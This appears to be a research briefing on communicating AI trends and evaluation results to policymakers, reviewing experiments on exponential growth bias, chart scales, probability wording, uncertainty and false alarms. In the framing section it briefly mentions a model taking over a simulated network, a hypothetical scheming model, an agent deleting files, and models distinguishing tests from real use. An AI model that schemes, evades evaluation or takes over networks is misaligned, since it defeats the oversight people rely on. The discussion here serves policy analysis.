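The most useful experiment for a briefing writer compares different descriptions of the same growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the country's schools and non-essential shops were closed. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They received a fixed payment and agreed not to use calculators, because the experiment was about intuition.

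The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Without countermeasures, cases would grow by 26% a day and reach about 1 million in 30 days. Measures such as hand-washing and social distancing would cut growth to 9% a day, leaving about 13,000 cases. The measures would therefore prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days, or equivalently delay the millionth case by about 50 days.

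Each student saw one of four versions. Two gave growth rates, and two gave the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Some students estimated how many cases the measures would prevent, and others estimated how much time the measures would gain.

| Version | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates, cases prevented | 986,000 cases | 8,600 cases | 94% |
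| Doubling times, cases prevented | 984,000 cases | 82,000 cases | 87% |
| Growth rates, time gained | 50 days | 60 days | 44% |
| Doubling times, time gained | 50 days | 50 days | 36% |

Expressing growth as doubling times raised the median estimate of cases prevented almost tenfold, but the estimate was still about a twelfth of the correct figure. Asking about time instead of cases made a much bigger difference. When students were given doubling times and asked about time, the median answer was exactly right.

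Although the median answer was correct in the best version, over a third of students still underestimated the benefit and many others overestimated it. The errors no longer leaned towards underestimation, which helps a committee that pools its members' judgements more than a minister who decides alone.

Students also forecast the number of cases with and without the measures. For the fast-growing outbreak, the correct answer was about 1 million cases, but the median forecast was 15,000 among students given growth rates and 256,000 among those given doubling times. Students who estimated how long the outbreak would take to reach 1 million cases gave the correct median answer, 30 days, whether they were given growth rates or doubling times.

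These forecasts also allow a rough check of the explanations. A student who drew a straight line, adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, would have reached about 8,570. The median forecast of 15,000 is higher, so the typical student expected some acceleration. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, that median corresponds to a β of 0.39, compared with 0.80 for students who saw doubling times. For the slow-growing outbreak, the median forecast of students who saw growth rates corresponds to a β of 0.63. No single β fits both outbreaks, so the formula is probably too simple, and people seem to do worse when growth is fast.

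Time questions are easier partly because errors in the doubling time affect them less. The time to grow from N₀ to a target *T* is *d* × log₂(*T*/N₀), which is proportional to the doubling time *d*. If someone overestimates the doubling time by 10%, their estimate of the time will also be 10% too long, but their forecast of the amount could be too low by half. The scenario's numbers also made the calculation easier, since 30 days is exactly ten doublings of three days. The advantage of doubling times might be smaller with figures like 3.6 months.

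### Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) looked more closely at the 227 students who had estimated numbers of cases. Most were studying for a bachelor's or master's degree, and the most common subjects were law, medicine and architecture. Schonger and Sele describe them as the kind of people who might one day become elected officials or judges.

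Most of these students expected others to underestimate exponential growth, but most also underestimated it themselves. In the growth-rate group, 83% said that most other participants' answers for the fast-growing outbreak would be too low, and 90% gave answers that were too low. In the doubling-time group, the figures were 91% and 67%. A briefing that only reminds officials that "humans are bad at exponentials" may therefore achieve little.

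Students found it especially hard to judge the effect of a change in the growth rate. The number of cases prevented is the forecast without the measures minus the forecast with them, but students who estimated this number before making the two forecasts usually gave less than their forecasts implied. Schonger and Sele estimate that these answers were about 37% of the implied figure when growth was described with growth rates and 14% when it was described with doubling times. Among students who made the two forecasts first, the figures were 69% and 81%. A writer explaining what a policy would change could therefore show the outcome with and without it before giving the difference.

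Schonger and Sele also recommend the "rule of 72", in which dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. At 9% a day, cases double in about eight days. The rule is less exact for fast growth but still close enough for a meeting. At 26% a day, it gives 2.8 days when the true figure is three.

### Warnings and intermediate steps

More specific help worked better in three experiments with American adults (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*). The participants joined in late March 2020 through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

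In the first experiment, people guessed the number of American coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, and on average they underestimated the growth by 46%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so the same misunderstanding can make people overrate a problem early and underrate it later. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues link to President Trump's public remarks about the low number of early cases.

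In the second experiment, half the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase and that American cases were doubling every three days. The warning partly corrected their guesses and increased their support for social distancing.

In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half first had to write down forecasts for four dates in between. That group's final forecasts were on average 173% higher than the others', and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly.

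Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third experiment with German political science students in November 2020. The bias was about as strong as in the American version, although they had expected it to be smaller because the students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard about exponential growth for months. Students who received help gave forecasts 142% higher on average, but this help went further than in the American version. It included the advice to double the figure every three days, which the other students had to work out for themselves.

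The effect on policy views was harder to reproduce. The help significantly raised support for only one of four measures, limits on social contact (p = 0.037), and made almost no difference to views on closing restaurants or wearing masks. Even if the help had no effect and the four answers were unrelated, there would be nearly a one in five chance of at least one result below the usual 0.05 threshold. With only 124 students, the experiment could also easily have missed real effects. It is good evidence that intermediate steps raise forecasts, but weak evidence that better forecasts change people's views on policy.

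Jäckle and Ettensperger also estimate that 10–15% of the American participants may not have read the questions properly or may have clicked at random. Careless answers push the average up because a forecast can be far too high but can't fall below zero, so they may account for some of the apparent growth in people's forecasts.

### Logarithmic and linear charts

On a linear chart, each step up the vertical axis adds the same amount. On a logarithmic chart, such as the one METR usually publishes, each step multiplies by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Specialists like logarithmic charts because a change in the growth rate shows up as a bend, but many other readers misunderstand these charts.

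In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of the US COVID‐19 death toll up to 18 April 2020, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had risen more. About 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. For an invented disease, the figures were 92% and 10%.

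The linear group also made better forecasts of the death toll a week ahead, though neither group did well. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave forecasts within the likely range from a standard statistical model. The logarithmic group's forecasts tended to be too high.

Romano and colleagues conclude that the choice of scale can change people's policy preferences, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups found no significant difference on any of the policy questions. Differences appeared only after adjusting for other factors. The group shown the linear scale then wanted businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer but was less supportive of closing them in the first place. One of the factors adjusted for was whether people had understood the chart, which depended strongly on which chart they saw.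 Adjusting for it can create a difference that the chart didn't cause.

A Canadian experiment found that neither linear nor logarithmic charts of COVID-19 cases affected people's views on policy. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 people in early April 2020, showing some a linear chart of Canadian cases, some a logarithmic one and some no chart. All three groups gave similar answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected to return to work. But 54% of respondents already gave the instruction the highest possible score, so there was little room for a chart to increase support. People may also have seen so many similar charts in the news that they learned nothing from one more.

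### Why the chart studies disagree

Other experiments found that logarithmic charts produce better forecasts. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several imaginary outbreaks and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Estimates were most accurate with a logarithmic scale, especially for the slower outbreaks. Volunteers underestimated most when they saw linear charts with an axis that ran up to 10,000 cases, ten times as high as the early data needed. This made the early growth look almost flat, as it would on a linear chart that compared a new outbreak with an advanced one.

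*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas et al., 2023) suggests that linear and logarithmic scales suit different tasks. In the study, 95 Lithuanian students of foreign languages or computer science saw charts of three outbreaks. On three questions about what the chart showed, 86–95% answered correctly with the linear scale and 42–54% with the logarithmic one. But when the students had to predict which of two other countries' paths an outbreak would follow, 60% were correct with the linear scale and 96% with the logarithmic one.

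Students made errors with both scales when they had to forecast a number, which should have been 640 cases. With the linear chart, language students forecast 282 on average and computer science students forecast 414. Forecasts from the logarithmic chart averaged about 1,100. Someone who wants decision makers to worry can therefore get a higher forecast from the same data by switching to a logarithmic scale, and Melnik-Leroy and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation.

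The distinction between reading and forecasting doesn't explain everything, because Romano's respondents also forecast better with the linear chart. One likely reason is that by mid-April 2020 American deaths were no longer growing exponentially but rising by roughly 2,000 a day, so a straight line on the linear chart forecast them well. Hutzler's imaginary outbreaks were still growing much faster, and the volunteers had received an explanation of logarithmic scales. The best chart for forecasting may therefore depend on whether exponential growth will continue, which the reader usually can't know.

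A short lesson seems to help with both scales. After two explanatory slides, the proportion of students in Melnik-Leroy's study who correctly compared two increases on the logarithmic chart rose from 42% to 73% among language students and 96% among computer science students. On the linear chart, correct predictions of an outbreak's path rose from 61% to 93%. But some of the improvement could have come from practice or better labels, because every student received the lesson and then answered the same questions again using charts with more labels.

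The two groups had done about equally well before the lesson, despite their different training in mathematics. However, *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found, in a larger sample of 521 people, that those who knew more mathematics underestimated growth less. It also found that people do better when the points lie on a clean curve than when they are scattered around it. The points on charts of AI progress are usually scattered, so readers may underestimate the growth more than they would on a textbook curve.

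Another option is to give plain numbers instead of a chart. In an online experiment during the pandemic, with participants from many countries, people who saw past case counts as plain numbers underestimated future growth less than people who saw a graph. Those who underestimated more also reported following health advice less, although this doesn't prove that the misunderstanding caused the behaviour. Plain numbers don't eliminate the problem, though, since Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants also made large errors with them. A writer can safely include a short table beside a chart, but would be unwise to rely on the table.

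### How far the epidemic findings apply to AI

These experiments used epidemics, pollution, savings and abstract series. None tested forecasts of AI progress, so using their results to design a briefing about AI means arguing by analogy. Most participants were students or members of the public, and the evidence on officials is separate. The same arithmetic applies to any exponential trend, but epidemics differ from AI progress in several ways that affect the advice.

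People can track an epidemic by counting cases. Testing misses some infections, but a case in May means much the same as a case in March, and twice as many cases need roughly twice as many hospital beds. People disagree about which unit to use for AI progress, and the same progress can look different depending on the choice. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, while leading models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, so a minister who extends the index in a straight line is not making a mathematical error.

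A briefing could correct readers' exponential growth bias and still leave them badly overestimating the consequences, even if they forecast the time horizon correctly, because, as Kwa warned, twice the horizon doesn't mean twice the automation.

The causes of growth also differ between epidemics and AI. An epidemic grows exponentially at first because each infected person infects others, and it slows as fewer people are left to infect. The process linking one AI model's capability to the next is less well understood. Progress depends on research ideas, spending and the supply of chips, and any of these could change. Schonger and Sele point out that most real exponential processes eventually meet a limit. A logistic curve, which starts exponentially and then levels off, may therefore describe the long run better.

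It is hard to tell from early data whether growth will stay exponential or level off. Suppose a quantity starts out doubling every 3.6 months but can never exceed 100 times its starting level. After one year it has grown 9.2-fold, compared with 10-fold for pure exponential growth, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in most AI measurements. After two years it has grown 51-fold instead of 102-fold, and after three years 91-fold instead of 1,024-fold. A reader who corrects for exponential growth bias by assuming pure exponential growth would overestimate the three-year figure by a factor of eleven.

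The trend could also speed up, as METR's estimates suggest it has. An official who correctly extrapolated from the older seven-month doubling time would have forecast too little progress. The experiments offer help with calculating where a given curve leads, but not with choosing the right curve.

Asking how long AI growth will take to reach a given level is still useful because the answer is less sensitive to uncertain measurements than an estimate of the amount at a given date. A tenfold increase takes about 12 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and about 23 months if it is seven. A department told that the increase will take "one to two years" can plan for both cases. It is much harder to plan around being told that the quantity will be 11 to 102 times as large after two years. Time also shows more clearly what slowing AI development might achieve. A policy that lengthened the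 doubling time from 3.6 to seven months would delay the tenfold increase by about 11 months, though nobody has shown which policy would do that.

But a date is useful only if it marks when a meaningful threshold will be crossed. In Schonger and Sele's scenario, reaching 1 million cases was a definite event, whereas people disagree about what an AI model with a one-month time horizon could do. A date also sounds like a firm prediction, and readers may forget that it depends on the trend continuing.

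Feedback on AI forecasts is also slower than it was in the pandemic. New case counts arrived every day then, so someone who had forecast far too few cases would soon find out. METR added no new models to its chart for more than six months in 2026. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would more than triple in that period.

Warnings about the bias could also make some forecasts worse. Lammers's participants read theirs while cases were doubling every three days, so a higher forecast was usually more accurate. The same warning would probably also raise people's forecasts of a trend that was about to flatten, but none of these experiments tested this.

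## Which framings produce too little or too much reaction?

Two officials who agree about the trend can still react very differently to the same test result, often because of how it is worded. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, explores this in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model. He argues from reasoning rather than data, but experiments on climate reports, official statistics and weather warnings test parts of his argument.

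### One result, two readings

Many test results have the form "the model did X under condition Y". Leicht compares them to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. People who already worry about X conclude that the model can do it, while sceptics focus on Y and reply that the model misbehaved only because the testers set it up to.

AISI's April result, in which Mythos Preview took over an undefended simulated network from the inside, can produce too much or too little reaction. A worried minister may conclude that AI can now take over companies, while a sceptical one may dismiss the result because the network was undefended.

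Leicht thinks both kinds of reader are mistaken. He sees a dangerous ability as often just a by-product of general progress, and is more concerned about how often a model uses it unprompted or how easily customers can access it. But people outside laboratories also prompt models to do harmful things, so a test that does the same may be realistic. For the simulated network, it would be useful to ask how many real companies have defences as weak.

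The double reading also makes rules hard to write. Suppose a law barred the release of any model that schemes, meaning it secretly works against its developers' intentions. Safety advocates would say the law applied to a model as soon as testers got it to scheme. Opponents would call the test a toy example, and the law's wording would not settle who was right.

### "Could", "can" and "will"

Press coverage also tends to omit how often the model did X. Leicht suggests that it separates three levels at best, saying a model "could" do something if the rate is above zero, "can" if above 10%, and "will" if above 90%. A 1% rate makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate.

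Suppose a company runs an AI agent 10,000 times a day, and in some runs the agent deletes files it should have kept. If this happens in 1% of runs, it damages 100 jobs a day, which the company might manage with backups. If it happens in 50% of runs, it damages 5,000, and nobody would use the agent. A director who reads only that the agent "could delete files" doesn't know the rate, and may ban an agent that fails 1% of the time or buy one that fails 50% of the time.

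Leicht adds that evaluators and developers both benefit from dramatic findings. Evaluators get attention, and developers get advertising, because a frightening ability suggests a powerful model. Developers can favour such results by choosing what to feature in a system card and whom to give access. Some evaluators also share funders with groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations. All of this gives sceptics an easy reason to ignore a result, though it doesn't make the result false.

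### Alarming results, ordinary releases

Leicht worries most about a repeated pattern in which a developer publishes a troubling result, releases the model anyway, and nothing terrible follows. When he wrote, no country required a model to achieve particular test results before release, and evaluators rarely said whether a developer should release a model.

According to Leicht, if the results show serious danger now, the releases are a scandal and evaluators should be demanding that they stop. He believes instead that the results only show where the technology is heading, which makes the releases acceptable and the dramatic presentation misleading. He expects opponents of regulation to say later that evaluators had worried about o1 too, and that o1 did no great harm.

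That reply would be unfair to an evaluator who never predicted harm from o1. It could still persuade people who remember the alarm but not what it was about.

### Leicht's remedies and their difficulties

For results about models misbehaving on their own, Leicht wants headlines to report a model's propensity, meaning how often it misbehaves, instead of whether testers can get it to misbehave at all. This would answer the objection that the testers asked for the behavior. But the International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low rate in testing may not hold in real use. Propensity also matters less for deliberate misuse, where the attacker supplies the intention. For misuse, Leicht asks evaluators to explain how much more harm attackers could do with the model than without it, which is much harder to measure than a capture-the-flag score.

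Leicht also wants each evaluation to end in a recommendation, on a scale from "don't release" to "release without limits". Outsiders could then check whether anyone had raised a false alarm. He concedes that this would strain evaluators' mandate, because deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement rather than a measurement. He suggests that a neutral body could combine the results and make the recommendation instead.

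His simplest proposal is to label each result as evidence about the current model or about future ones. Adding the label takes little effort, but it can quickly become outdated. RAND's trial of AI-assisted novices had reassuring results, but a model released within weeks of the trial's end made them out of date.

Leicht would also separate the companies that run evaluations from the groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. He admits that turning evaluators into ordinary businesses also has risks. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, helped draft a California AI bill and was also involved in a for-profit evaluation company. Leicht thinks this overlap reduced political support for the bill before Hendrycks resolved the overlap.

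### "A serious possibility"

When a briefing gives a probability, it often does so in words. Sherman Kent, who worked on US intelligence estimates, describes how this can mislead in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951 his office told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

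Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording. Their odds ranged from about 20% to 80%, so the writers had not agreed either. Suppose preparing for the attack cost $40 million and would prevent a $100 million loss. Preparing would be worthwhile at any probability above 40%, so the same three words would have supported it if they meant 80% but not if they meant 20%.

Kent matched phrases to probabilities in a short table. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about twelve. He had first tried eleven levels but gave up because the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers never to strengthen it with words such as "serious" or "distinct". By that rule, a minister who reads "the model could help attackers" learns only that the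 chance is not zero.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also said many readers would ignore the definitions, and Kent regretfully agreed. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

### What readers of climate reports understood

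The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a table like Kent's. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether the table works by showing 223 volunteers at an American university 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some of them altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group had no guide to the terms, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time.

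| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Readers whose whole range fitted, no guide | With the guide available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 5% | 8% |

The test was so strict that a reader who thought "likely" meant 60% to 90% did not count as fitting, although the misunderstanding is small. But for "very unlikely", about half of the readers in each group gave a range entirely above 10%. Double negatives may have caused some of that confusion, because one of the altered sentences used "very unlikely" for the chance that heat waves would not become more frequent.

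A later study covered almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of people, in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that readers in every sample took terms such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority read "very likely" as a probability of around 70%.

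Because of this drift towards the middle, words for probability tend to weaken both strong warnings and strong reassurances. If an evaluator writes that criminals will "very likely" misuse a model, a reader who takes that to mean 70% allows a 30% chance that they won't. The IPCC defines "very likely" as at least 90%, which leaves at most a 10% chance. The same reader may overrate a danger that the evaluator calls "very unlikely".

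Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", made readers' interpretations more accurate and more alike across languages. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of readings that matched the IPCC's meaning. Even then, only about 40% of readers gave matching figures. In a SciDev.Net article by Verma, Howgego and Padma, Budescu said that some people's own views of the event may have influenced their answers. The same could easily happen with a claim about AI.

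Budescu also recommends redefining the terms to match ordinary usage, because most people don't reserve "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. When he and his colleagues derived new boundaries from American answers and applied them to British and Australian ones, the match rose from 26% to around 40%. He would also let writers narrow a range when they have good evidence, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

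### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many experts fear that people will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the rest read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

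Trust in the number averaged 4.5 when no uncertainty was given, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. The vague sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, while the range did not change it.

Van der Bles and her colleagues combined four of the experiments and found that a range reduced trust in the number, but only slightly more than a quarter as much as a vague statement did. Readers' opinions about immigration did not affect how they responded to uncertainty in migration figures. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as those who didn't.

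These figures described the present, whereas warnings about AI often concern the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,309 British people saw either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591, with a range of 371 to 1,081, and even that wide range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. In a larger study of current hospital figures, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a vague statement lowered it by 0.26.

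Average reactions can hide a minority who react badly. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which ranges suggested honesty and competence to 25–49% of people but dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%. Those proportions are easier to accept for a statistics office with many readers than for an adviser writing only for one minister, who may be in that minority.

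Ranges may also preserve trust partly because readers pay them little attention. In Kerr's British study, people who saw a range rated the figure as no more uncertain than people who saw none. Van der Bles and her colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range from under two hours to over 20, could therefore seem about as certain as an estimate accurate to within minutes. An adviser who gives such a range also needs to explain what would be different at each end.

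Adding only "estimated" or "around" accomplished nothing. It did no harm to trust, but readers thought the number was as certain as before.

### False alarms

Leicht's fear that people will learn to ignore evaluators is a version of what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Even justified warnings about unlikely but costly events can often look like false alarms. If a precaution costs $1,000 and would prevent a $5,000 loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the loss is above 20%. Near that threshold, no loss would have followed about four out of five justified warnings, even without the precaution.

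*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) used costs like these in a game where players decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, given a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Over 60 nights, advice that followed the 20% rule recommended salting 45 times. The roads did not freeze on 29 of those nights, so 64% of the warnings were false alarms even though the advice was the best available.

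Raising the threshold for a warning to 40% cut the false-alarm rate to 53% but increased the number of freezes without a warning from 2 to 11. Someone who followed the advice exactly would have lost $70,000 instead of $55,000.

LeClerc and Joslyn found that people made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, but also when it was very low. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Telling people the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

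Evidence from real warnings is also divided. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) combined four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States with records of false alarms in their counties. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to report taking protective action. Most thought their local warnings were more reliable than they were.

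This finding is limited because people reported their own behaviour, and because false alarms made up almost 90% of warnings in the average participant's county, which left few counties with reliable warnings for comparison. Lim and colleagues also describe studies with contrary results. In one, Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates, after accounting for the storms' strength and the length of the warning. In another, false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the weather service.

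Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an online experiment in which people spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Forecasts with many false alarms led them to spend less than accurate forecasts did. Forecasts that often missed danger led them to spend more, even in seasons forecast to be safe, because they no longer trusted those forecasts. An evaluator who wrongly declares a model safe may therefore lead decision makers to overreact later.

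The article also describes Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, where the evacuation siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Every alarm was a malfunction, with no stated probability that might have excused it.

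According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcano warnings, people stop complying fastest when they see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. A year without attacks would make "this model will enable attacks on hospitals" look wrong, but it wouldn't disprove "the chance of such an attack this year has risen from 2% to 6%."

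None of these studies tests Leicht's claim directly. An AI developer that publishes an alarming result and releases the model the same day can appear to treat its own warning as unimportant, which weather forecasters do not do. People may learn more from the release than from the lack of a disaster. The false-alarm research makes Leicht's worry plausible, but it also suggests that occasional mistaken warnings do less damage than the fable implies.

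### A recommendation, a probability or both

Leicht's proposed recommendations would spare busy readers from interpreting a score. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this kind of advice on 240 American students. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Each student saw the probability of the loss, a recommendation, both or neither.

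Recommendations worked better than probabilities when they told students to do what would have been sensible without a forecast, and worse when they told students to depart from that default. Recommendations to depart from it suffered more from the cry-wolf effect, because they sounded certain and were sometimes wrong. Giving students both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up, Bolton and Katok explained how they had worked out the recommendations, but found little evidence that an explanation could replace the probability.

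Most governments let a release go ahead by default. Following a "Don't release" recommendation would mean departing from that default, which is the situation where a recommendation without probabilities did worst. This is a reason to add probabilities to Leicht's scale rather than abandon it, since students who saw both a recommendation and probabilities did well.

Showing people a probability can also make them react too little. In other versions of the road-salting game, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 17%. When the chance was only slightly above that, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature. A figure such as 20% probably sounded too small to act on.

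The same thing could happen with a severe but improbable AI risk. The bank in the earlier example could spend £5 million on repairs to prevent half of a £200 million loss, so the repairs are worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 5%. A board that hears only that the chance is 10% may feel reassured. If it also hears about the 5% threshold, it can see that the risk is twice the level needed to justify the repairs.

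### Frightening messages

Some writers use fear to overcome indifference, while others avoid it because they expect it to cause denial or paralysis. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people in total, from experiments that compared frightening messages with milder ones or none. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who received one scored higher on these outcomes than about 61% of the comparison group.

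Messages that used fear had a larger effect when they also told people that they could do something about the danger, and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. Fear did not backfire in any of the circumstances studied. Fear without advice still had some effect, so the claim that it simply paralyses people is too strong.

The role of advice fits two established theories of how people respond to threats. *A Walk in the Park?*, a study of weather warnings on phones, explains that in both theories people comply when they see a serious threat and believe they can cope with it. A hospital director who reads that AI can now find software flaws quickly has a reason to worry, and a briefing that also lists which systems to repair first gives the director a way to respond.

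This research shows that fear is persuasive, but not that it leads to a proportionate response. The experiments counted movement towards the recommended action as success, without measuring whether the action's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A frightening message about a weak test result could therefore count as a success by causing an over-reaction. Much of the evidence also concerns personal health, where the person who is afraid is usually the one who benefits from acting.

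### Catastrophic and everyday AI risks

Critics often say that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from existing harms, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits.

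Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms in any case. This is good evidence that, at least in the short term, talk of catastrophe doesn't distract the public from immediate harms.

The experiments are weaker evidence about governments than about individuals, because they measured concern after a few headlines, not how officials divide money or time. A legislature that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another, even if its members worry about both issues. The experiments also show that headlines can easily raise concern about catastrophe without any new evidence about how likely it is, and concern raised that way is a poor basis for an emergency measure.

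### Which way each framing errs

The table lists the framings with the strongest experimental support first. Support is "strong" if it comes from several experiments with consistent results, or one very large experiment, on how people read or trusted a message. Few of the experiments measured a policy response, so the table's judgments about whether a framing produces too little or too much reaction are partly inference.

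| Framing | Likely error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Very likely", with no number | Under-reaction, because readers hear a lower probability | Strong |
| "Very unlikely", with no number | Over-reaction, because readers hear a higher probability | Strong, though double negatives may exaggerate it |
| "There is some uncertainty" | Under-reaction, because readers trust the figure less | Strong |
| A frightening message with no advice | A weaker response than the same message with advice | Strong, mostly outside AI |
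| A figure with a numerical range | Little loss of trust, but readers may miss how wide the range is and react to the central figure | Strong on trust, moderate on width |
| A growth rate instead of a doubling time | Under-reaction | Moderate, from epidemics |
| Headlines about AI catastrophe | More concern, whether or not the evidence has changed | Moderate, from three experiments |
| A bare recommendation to depart from the default | Under-reaction, especially after false alarms | Moderate, from students playing a game |
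| A low probability with no break-even point | Under-reaction to severe risks | Weak to moderate, also from games |
| Repeated alarms with no consequences | Under-reaction to the next alarm | Mixed on false alarms, untested for AI releases |
| "The model did X", without condition Y | Over-reaction by worried readers, dismissal by sceptics | Argument only |
| "The model could do X", without a rate | Over-reaction to rare behaviour, under-reaction to common behaviour | Argument and Kent's example |

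Stating the probability as a number avoids two problems with writing "almost certain" to compensate for readers who water down "very likely". The stronger phrase would mislead readers who take it at face value, and it would look like a worse false alarm if the event didn't happen.

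## Do officials and executives respond to evidence as the public does?

Most of the experiments described so far used students or members of the public. Ministers and mayors have more practice at large decisions, staff who brief them and voters who can remove them, so they might read evidence better or worse. Researchers who gave similar tasks to politicians and civil servants mostly found the same errors. Vis and Stolwijk (*In ‘A League of Their Own?’*) describe a meta-analysis by Kertzer that pooled experiments run on both elites and the public and found little evidence of a difference between the two groups. The differences that appeared were usually in attitudes, and arose mostly because elites are older, better educated and more often male.

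The tasks in these studies were about topics such as school meals, tax letters and disease outbreaks, so applying the results to AI is again an argument by analogy.

### Good news, bad news and wide ranges

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or practitioners such as aid agency employees.

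Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme of cash payments or school meals would raise school enrolment, and said how sure they were. They then saw new results and estimated again. The results included a figure two percentage points above or below the participant's first estimate, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none. Before seeing any results, policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes.

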